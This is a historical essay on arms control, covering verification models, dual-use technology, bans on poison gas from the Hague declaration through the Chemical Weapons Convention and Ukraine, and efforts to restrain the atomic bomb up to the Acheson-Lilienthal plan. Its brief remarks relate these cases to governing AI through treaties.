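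In their model, one country might arm and a rival watches it. Each attempt to build a new weapon costs the first country something and may or may not succeed. The rival can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. Alternatively, the two can make a deal in which the first country stays unarmed and gets better terms in their other disputes. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the deal can deter secret cheating when

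*chance of losing the deal × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying*

The deal is worth what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the rival can offer no more than that as a reward. The first country loses the reward if monitors catch it building the weapon or if it finishes the weapon, because in the model everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately.

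Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of gaining 100. The temptation is the expected net gain, 10 minus 2, or 8. If the deal is worth 20 to the country, deterring an attempt takes at least a 40 percent chance of losing the deal. Successful attempts account for 10 percentage points of that. The other 30 must come from monitors catching a third of the 90 percent of attempts that fail.

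Suppose a ban deters a country from cheating only if its rival would catch at least a third of attempts. If the rival's spies and satellites can do that on their own, the two sides need no inspectors. Otherwise the country has to allow inspections, which may also show the rival where its bases are weak. If catching more than half of attempts would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal, the two sides can agree on any detection rate between a third and a half. If the rival would prefer to attack once the rate passed a quarter, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

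Without this danger, the two countries in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The result does not extend to a weapon whose first success is fatal, because in the model the rival survives and keeps bargaining.

How much sensitive information inspections reveal depends on what is banned. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large reactors and enrichment plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, because a small team could do the work quickly and disguise it as tests of ordinary explosives.

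### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein feared for his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding something.

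Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Checking aircraft would have meant inspecting factories that also made civilian planes. Britain resisted such inspections, partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing this "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

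The superpowers faced the same difficulty when they discussed banning intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

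These three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also believe that if inspections had posed no danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. This is less certain, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Good monitoring also could not save the naval treaties when Germany and Japan no longer wanted them.

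Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that much of the discussion of arms control is about how to prove compliance without inviting espionage, but that an earlier question is why adversaries negotiate at all. Still, formal inspection has been rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other fields since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have since abandoned.

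An independent inspectorate could reduce the danger of spying by reporting only whether a country was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and the infiltration of the weapons inspection teams in Iraq shows that such trust is hard to earn.

### Dual-use technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual use does not help much in judging whether governments can control it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two properties that matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply armed forces and the economy have integrated the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

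| | Few uses | Uses throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements possible if inspections are narrow or unnecessary (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970) |

One study classified 24 technologies and counted 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time. Five episodes fell into the dead zone, and only one of those led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In the other categories, governments often found a way to make limits work.

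Nuclear technology is the most encouraging example for supporters of bans. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy, and a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed nuclear inspections in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from the nuclear industry, but not that the inspectors would learn about the country's armed forces. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

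Weapons for attacking satellites are a less hopeful case. The superpowers tried to negotiate limits in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach it to disable it. The Soviets wanted the agreement to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but by then both countries used satellites for so many purposes that Washington considered the resulting loss of secrets unacceptable.

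In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still left from large, well-known launch pads, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise this visible difference, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Both probably mattered, because clearer satellite photographs would have helped little if the two kinds of rocket had still looked the same.

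Vaynman and Volpe did the classification themselves, and only two episodes fell into the most favourable category, so their evidence for it is thin. However, they avoided making the theory look better than it was by leaving out general components such as microprocessors. No treaty has limited these, but governments would gain little from limiting them anyway.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in software and it will have uses almost everywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports similar doubts among critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons, who point out that AI is harder to detect and that private companies do much of the work. Some proposals would therefore monitor the chips instead of the software. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what countries do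 with them rather than whether they have them. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done, which makes this a poor substitute for a ban on anything that might cause extinction.

### When people have held back

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They conclude that a restriction's success depends on whether governments want it, given how useful and how horrible the weapon seems, and whether they can make it work. Usefulness matters most. Popes forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but European armies used them widely by the end of the twelfth century.

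They also find that complete bans tend to last longer than rules that allow some uses. Governments tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, but the limits collapsed in wartime. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference.

Scharre and Lamberth find that preemptive bans have an advantage, since no army has to give up a weapon it already depends on, and a disadvantage, since no government knows how valuable the weapon might have been. People who draft bans are bad at predicting a new weapon's technical details, so Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining the weapon by the effect its makers intend. This makes the ban harder to evade but also harder to verify, because an inspector can't measure an intention.

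Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has looked more widely for technologies that people delayed or abandoned. He lists about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller was never built, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet.

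People have abandoned technologies for very different reasons. Some worried about danger or wanted to honour a treaty, while others ran out of money or lost a bureaucratic fight. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. He also describes Japan's turn away from firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns as a 250-year ban, although Scharre and Lamberth say Japan never officially outlawed guns. The government brought the gunsmiths to one city, paid them salaries and ordered only a few hundred guns every two years. Japan showed remarkable restraint, but one government controlled the whole industry and had no treaty to enforce.

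AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people who gave up a valuable technology because of harm that would not directly affect them, such as danger to strangers. This excludes projects that were merely bad investments. A leading example is geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but much of that benefit would go to the world as a whole, so any one country has less incentive to pursue it than the total suggests. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) also discusses nuclear power and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. None of the three is a weapon, and many countries have built nuclear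 power stations, so these cases are better evidence that caution can slow a technology than that a worldwide ban would hold.

### Whether bans work or only seem to

Past bans may look more effective than they were, because governments are more willing to forbid weapons that they don't want. Suppose they ban ten weapons and eight remain unused, so the bans appear to succeed 80 percent of the time. If six of those eight would have gone unused anyway, the bans worked for only two of the four weapons that would otherwise have been used. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many successful bans cover weapons that were not particularly effective, and a ban on a powerful AI would be much harder to enforce.

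The historical record is also biased against cases of restraint. Maas points out that historians notice a broken treaty or a frightening new weapon, whereas a machine that nobody built may appear only in a footnote. People may later assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers stopped because they thought it was dangerous. Correcting for this bias can go too far, since many abandoned ideas really were impractical.

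A better reply to the charge of selection bias is that demand for a weapon can change, and a ban may itself lower it. Poison gas has some military value even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, yet most armies have given it up. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to fear of retaliation and partly to the old belief that poison is a shameful way to kill. The drafters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions seem to have understood the value of stigma, since they wrote a simple prohibition and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. If a weapon becomes disgraceful, a government gains less by having it, and a ban can survive with weaker inspections.

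Professional norms can also deter scientists. A biologist who expects to lose her job and her colleagues' respect has less to gain from a forbidden experiment, and those colleagues are well placed to notice it. But norms have less influence over a secret military programme, whose members may be promoted for the same work.

People did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them, so a preemptive ban has less stigma to support it. People's long-standing disgust at poison would extend to an engineered virus, but a dangerous AI might look much like the useful products people already have.

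## Poison gas, banned in 1899 and used in 1915

Governments banned gas shells before any army had one ready to use. In 1899 their delegates met at The Hague, at the Russian tsar's invitation, to discuss limits on weapons. They could not agree to cap the size of armies, but they adopted three declarations on particular weapons. The first banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When a second Hague conference renewed that ban in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The other two declarations banned expanding bullets and gas shells.

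Parties to the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a non-party joined either side. The declaration did not limit research, manufacture or stockpiling, and it assigned nobody to check compliance. The words "sole object" were probably meant to exempt ordinary explosive shells, which also give off harmful fumes.

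According to *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, only the United States voted against the gas declaration, while Britain made its own vote conditional on unanimity. Britain joined in 1907, and Solis, in *Gas, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Treaties*, counts 27 states that had done so by then. The American delegate on the naval committee was Captain Alfred Mahan, a famous theorist of sea power, who gave three reasons for his vote:

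- Nobody had such a shell in practical use or had tested one properly, so the delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or would cause needless injury.
- People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, and every navy now used them without scruple.
- It was illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when the law allowed a navy to sink an ironclad at midnight and drown four or five hundred sailors.

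Mahan's first reason is a fair one, and an early version of the Collingridge dilemma. His last reason goes too far, because war always permits something just as bad, so the same argument would rule out almost any limit on weapons. Secretary of State John Hay, who gave Mahan his instructions, had a more practical doubt. In a passage that the U.S. Naval Institute (1927) later printed, Hay questioned whether an agreement would survive "the temptations to which men and nations may be exposed in time of conflict".

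Another American, Captain William Crozier, identified the weakness in the drafting, although he was discussing expanding bullets. He warned against trying to "cover a principle by the specification of details", because a designer could avoid the forbidden detail and still violate the principle. He wanted a general rule against bullets that did more than disable a man, but the conference never voted on it.

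### How Germany got round the declaration

In October 1914 the German army fired 3,000 shells at British troops, who did not notice that they contained an irritant. The High Command then asked its scientists for something better. *Chemical Warfare in World War I* (Heller) reports that its only guideline was to circumvent the Hague declaration, which banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gas. The scientists produced a howitzer shell that held seven pounds of tear gas and an explosive charge. Because the shell also threw out splinters, spreading gas was not its sole object. The Germans fired over 18,000 of these shells at Russian positions in January 1915, but the liquid did not vaporise in the cold.

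The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing gas from cylinders instead of firing it in shells. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French trenches. Chlorine damages the lungs until they fill with fluid, and the men had no masks. Two French divisions collapsed and left a gap more than four miles wide. But the German commanders had treated the attack as an experiment and had no reserves to send through the gap.

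Nobody knows how many people died that day. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) puts the number between 800 and 1,400, and notes that the Germans who took the trenches reported finding few bodies. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues) gives at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured. Jones attributes the familiar figure of 5,000 dead to Allied propaganda, but Hughes (2015) repeated it in The Independent on the centenary.

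Germany released the gas at Ypres from cylinders rather than projectiles, so on a literal reading it had kept its promise. When a member of the British parliament raised this a month later, the minister Harold Tennant replied that the declaration was obviously aimed at the gas, not the means of spreading it (Hansard (1915)). Germany argued that the delegates had wanted to protect men from gas shells they could not see coming and had no chance to escape (Evening Post, *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915)). It also accused France of using gas first, with some justification, since the French army had issued tear-gas cartridges that February.

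A bigger problem with the literal reading was that all the major powers had also ratified a Hague rule against poison and poisoned weapons, which made no exception for cylinders (NDU Press, 2020).

Fear of retaliation did not restrain Germany, because its leaders believed the Allies lacked the chemical industry to respond. The British cabinet approved the use of gas five days after the attack, and British troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September, some of which blew back. Over 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital as gas cases and seven died, while Jones found no report of a German killed by the gas. Both sides moved on to phosgene, which is far more toxic, and then to mustard gas, which blisters the skin and blinds. The Red Cross appealed in February 1918 for an end to gas warfare, but neither side was willing. By then the declaration had lapsed under its own terms, because the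 United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war in 1917.

Jones estimates that gas killed about 18,000 people in the whole war, less than 0.2 percent of battlefield deaths, and injured around half a million. An older count exceeds 90,000 deaths, but more than half of those are Russian, and Russian records are poor. He also suspects, though this is hard to test, that the ban may have made matters worse, because people who had believed in civilised warfare abandoned restraint faster once an enemy broke the rules. The ban did have some effect on Britain, whose government was still considering in April 1915 whether tear gas was legal.

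### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The victors forbade Germany to acquire or possess chemical weapons but accepted no such limit themselves. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, many delegates thought a general ban was unrealistic. *Addressing Chemical Weapons* gives their reasons: ordinary explosives also release noxious gases, nobody could supervise all chemical research, and honest countries would be at a disadvantage against cheats.

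Three years later, the Geneva Protocol closed the gap that Germany had used at Ypres. It banned the use of poison gas in war, however delivered, and of bacteriological weapons, but its parties could still make and store both. The text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network binds them only "as between themselves", and Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many others reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. In practice, the protocol was therefore a promise not to use gas first, and any country that meant to retaliate needed a stockpile.

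Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia in 1935, although both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use in war. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Nazi Germany murdered prisoners in gas chambers on an enormous scale. But the armies fighting in Europe used almost no gas on the battlefield, although they had far more of it than in 1915.

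Deterrence explains much of this. Winston Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would use gas against German targets if Germany gassed Soviet troops, and Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which were much deadlier than anything the Allies had, but an adviser reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. The best evidence for deterrence is that gas was used against Ethiopia and China, which could not retaliate in kind, while Japan used far less gas against American and British forces, which could.

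Jones prefers a simpler explanation, that other weapons worked better. When the Germans first used mustard gas, in July 1917, they fired 50,000 shells and killed 95 of the soldiers who reached British casualty stations, roughly one for every 500 shells. Masks had made gas a poor way to kill trained troops, and a cloud that depends on the wind is little help to a fast-moving army. But the same bombardment almost silenced the British guns for two days, and mustard gas is good at keeping attackers off a piece of ground. In 1940 Britain planned to use it on its own beaches if the Germans landed. Gas also worked against Ethiopians without masks. An enemy with good masks usually had gas of its own, so historians find it hard to tell how much armies held back because gas was of little use and how much because they feared retaliation.

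The evidence that stigma restrained the use of gas is mixed. Roosevelt detested gas, and he reportedly rejected a proposal to use it on Iwo Jima, where the Japanese garrison could have done little to retaliate. Churchill, by contrast, asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany and told them that moral objections were absurd. They advised against it because it would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. Stigma may have had more effect in peacetime, by discouraging officers from training and planning for gas warfare, so that few were ready for it when war came.

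### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. The Geneva Protocol did not ban stockpiling, and Iraq's victims were too weak to deter the attacks. Governments finally banned possession in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997.

Parties to the CWC promise never to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons under any circumstances. They give up the right to retaliate in kind, and they may not attach reservations to the convention's articles. The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, which avoids the problem Crozier had described. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. For example, a town may keep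 chlorine to purify its water, but putting that chlorine in a bomb would make it a chemical weapon.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. A new party has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, seal the stocks and watch their destruction.

Governments also submit yearly declarations about their chemical industries. The convention has three lists of chemicals, based on how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for peaceful purposes. Nerve agents are on the strictest list, while phosgene is on the loosest because manufacturers need large quantities of it for plastics. Inspectors make routine visits to some of the declared plants. The 2027 budget covers 241 of these visits, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net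 Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most go years between visits.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so at a site it had not declared. The convention therefore allows any party to demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. The host can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors see only some rooms, which they pick at random. These rules are a practical version of the compromise between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman modelled.

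As far as the public record shows, nobody has requested a challenge inspection. If a government demanded one and inspectors found nothing, it would embarrass itself and appear to clear its rival, which might demand an inspection in return. The inspected country could also move a small stock of weapons in the days before inspectors got inside. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but the threat becomes less believable the longer it goes unused.

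The Chemical Weapons Convention has been much more successful at disarmament. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

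Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Investigators later found that Bashar al-Assad's forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. The use of sarin implied that Syria had made a false declaration or continued production. Chlorine was harder to control because Syria could legally buy it.

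At first the OPCW had no authority to say who was responsible for an attack. Its members granted that power in 2018, over Russia's objections, and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but neither step made Assad cooperate. Progress came after rebels overthrew him in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors to help clear what remained of his chemical weapons programme. Syria has since regained its rights, and in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Britain, which has helped to pay for the work, says that much remains to be done, including destroying the programme's other remnants and investigating past attacks.

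Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, have been used in much smaller quantities. In 2018 one of them nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Someone used another Novichok on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain blames Russia for both attacks and considers it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny with a different toxin, epibatidine, in 2024. Russia denies all of this.

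In 2017, months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. It could certify only what Russia had declared, and a routine inspection is unlikely to find an amount that fits in a perfume bottle. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichoks to its strictest list of controlled chemicals, although using them as weapons was already illegal.

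### Tear gas in Ukraine

The main dispute at the annual conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in November 2026 was about riot-control agents, much milder chemicals such as the tear gas CS that irritate the eyes and lungs for a short time. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use them but forbids them as a method of warfare. Soldiers who flee a trench to escape tear gas are easy to shoot, and an army under attack may mistake it for a lethal gas and retaliate with one. Armies in the First World War used tear gas before they used lethal gases.

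On 17 November, Ukraine published a report that counted 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces had used munitions containing riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. The OPCW did not confirm the 14,000 cases. In the best-documented case, Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade into a trench in September 2024. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that OPCW-approved laboratories found CS in samples from the scene. OPCW (2025) described other samples from the front that had also contained CS.

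These tests show that tear gas was on the battlefield, but not who put it there. During an earlier visit, the OPCW's staff had no mandate to find out where the grenades came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations a smear campaign and accused Ukraine of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Ukraine (2025) had already denied that its forces use any riot-control agents. In 1915 Germany admitted using gas and argued that the law allowed it, whereas in 2026 each side denies using it and accuses the other. That suggests the rule has become hard to dispute, although denials are easy to make.

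Thirty-four countries and the European Union asked the OPCW to identify the culprits. If it blamed Russia, its members could suspend Russia's rights, as they had Syria's, and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The United States and Britain have already imposed sanctions on Russian officials and organisations that they link to chemical attacks.

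## Attempts to hold back the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Physicists made the first attempt to hold back the atomic bomb. They had no power to ban it, so they tried to stop the knowledge needed to build it from spreading. Governments began to negotiate over the bomb only in late 1945, after the United States had dropped two on Japan.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. A neutron would break up an atomic nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which would break up further nuclei. If the number of reactions doubled at every step, one reaction would become more than 100 billion billion after 67 steps. Szilard did not yet know of an element that would behave this way. But he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, and he feared what Germany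 might do with such a weapon.

Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, offered it to the War Office, and in 1936 assigned it to the Admiralty so that the British government could keep it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) finds that the patent had almost no effect. It played no part in Britain's decision to take atomic weapons seriously, and nobody was going to respect intellectual property in a world war. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea independently in 1934 and did little with it.

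The idea became much more obvious after December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons could split uranium and published almost at once. Szilard, by then in New York, decided to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicists he thought most likely to see the implications, to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of a chain reaction in uranium within about a week of one another.

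Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back his results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. They published papers in Nature on 18 March and 22 April 1939, the second of which showed that fission released enough neutrons. On 29 April the New York Times reported on the possibility of enormous explosions. On the same day, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project began in the war office immediately afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that the French paper caused the German project, since German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

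Szilard's plan needed the consent of every team that could make the measurement, so one refusal was enough to defeat it. Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, because they wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected on principle, because he thought science had to be completely open to rise above national quarrels.

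Szilard had more success with his American colleagues. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner asked him whether to publish a paper on turning ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that might work in a bomb. Szilard realized, as Turner had not, that plutonium would be far easier to extract than uranium-235, the usual bomb material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous industrial effort, whereas plutonium is a different element and can be separated chemically. Turner agreed to delay publication.

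In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on uranium. If a paper looked useful to a bomb-maker, the committee asked the author to delay it. Authors generally agreed, though no law required them to. The committee came too late to stop a paper published that year on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other atomic scientists protested against its publication. The paper did little damage, because Soviet physicists made use of it only three years later, after spies had told them that plutonium mattered. However, Soviet scientists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing and guessed why.

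### Did the graphite secret stop a German reactor?

The strongest argument for Szilard's campaign concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. Fermi's measurements showed that pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. German scientists made their own measurements, perhaps with impure samples, and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water whose main source was a single plant in Norway. Germany captured the plant, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it and destroyed its stocks. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

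Ord thinks Fermi's silence "probably forced" Germany to rely on heavy water. British experience gives this some support, since scientists there made the same mistake about graphite as the Germans and learned of it only when the Americans told them.

But Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in the American journal Physical Review in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Ord mentions this in a footnote. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to overlook. The historian Mark Walker has argued, however, that German army officials knew purer graphite might work and chose heavy water because it looked cheaper. If he is right, they would have learned little from Fermi's paper.

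Germany's reactor programme also had problems unrelated to graphite. Its scientists arranged their uranium mostly in layers, although lumps spaced through the moderator work much better. They first tried the better arrangement in February 1945, and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. By April 1942, one of their experiments was already producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans managed it. But they did not use the result to argue for a much larger programme, an accident damaged their prototype, and the government gave the work a lower priority.

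Germany would still have been far from a bomb even with a working reactor. The American programme cost $1.8 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Szilard's secrecy may have delayed Germany somewhat, but the evidence is too weak to show that it prevented a German bomb.

### Why Szilard also wrote to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, while still urging secrecy, Szilard helped to start the American bomb programme. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he feared that Germany might already be working on a bomb, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August.

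The two efforts were consistent because Szilard was mainly afraid that Germany would be the only country with the bomb. Secrecy might delay the Germans, but after the French papers he could not expect it to stop them. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, reasoned the same way in 1940. They told the British government that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with another. Frisch later said the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had probably had it too.

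Einstein's letter had little effect at first. The Americans spent $15 million on the work over three years, and expanded it greatly only after a visitor from the British programme pressed them to act. Ord considers the race with Germany reasonable given what the scientists knew, although signs of American work slightly hastened the German effort. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a properly informed chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

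Anyone who wants to prevent a technology can end up in Szilard's position. He would have preferred a world without atomic bombs, but he could not trust the Germans to hold back, so he helped to build the bomb.

### The plan for international ownership

Bohr thought the Americans should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and then negotiate joint control. He proposed this to Winston Churchill in May 1944, who rejected it outright, and to Roosevelt that August. Ord believes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

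In December 1945 Joseph Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which relied on a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power agency. The board's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the board's only nuclear physicist and wrote most of the report. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows that the consultants started from their government's commitment to international control, which turned out to be weak.

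The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that refined uranium or made material for bombs, including the American ones. It would also run its own reactors and laboratories, and study weapons as well as peaceful uses. Countries could still build power stations and do research if the authority licensed and inspected them.

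The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because, if countries owned dual-use plants, an inspector would have to work out what each owner intended. If only the authority could own them, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. This would also stop countries from competing to build such plants, since none would be allowed to have one. The authority's scientists would know what to look for because they would be doing the same work.

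A country might still seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants could not rule that out, so they proposed spreading the plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed, no country would be left with all of them.

The plan also relied on denaturing, which meant mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element. The consultants hoped the mixture would still work as reactor fuel but would be useless in a bomb unless someone purified it, which would be very difficult. They admitted that the method was not foolproof. Others soon doubted it, and within two weeks of publication General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, convened leading scientists to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the planners gambled on a speculative technical fix that never worked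 out.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote the plan. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

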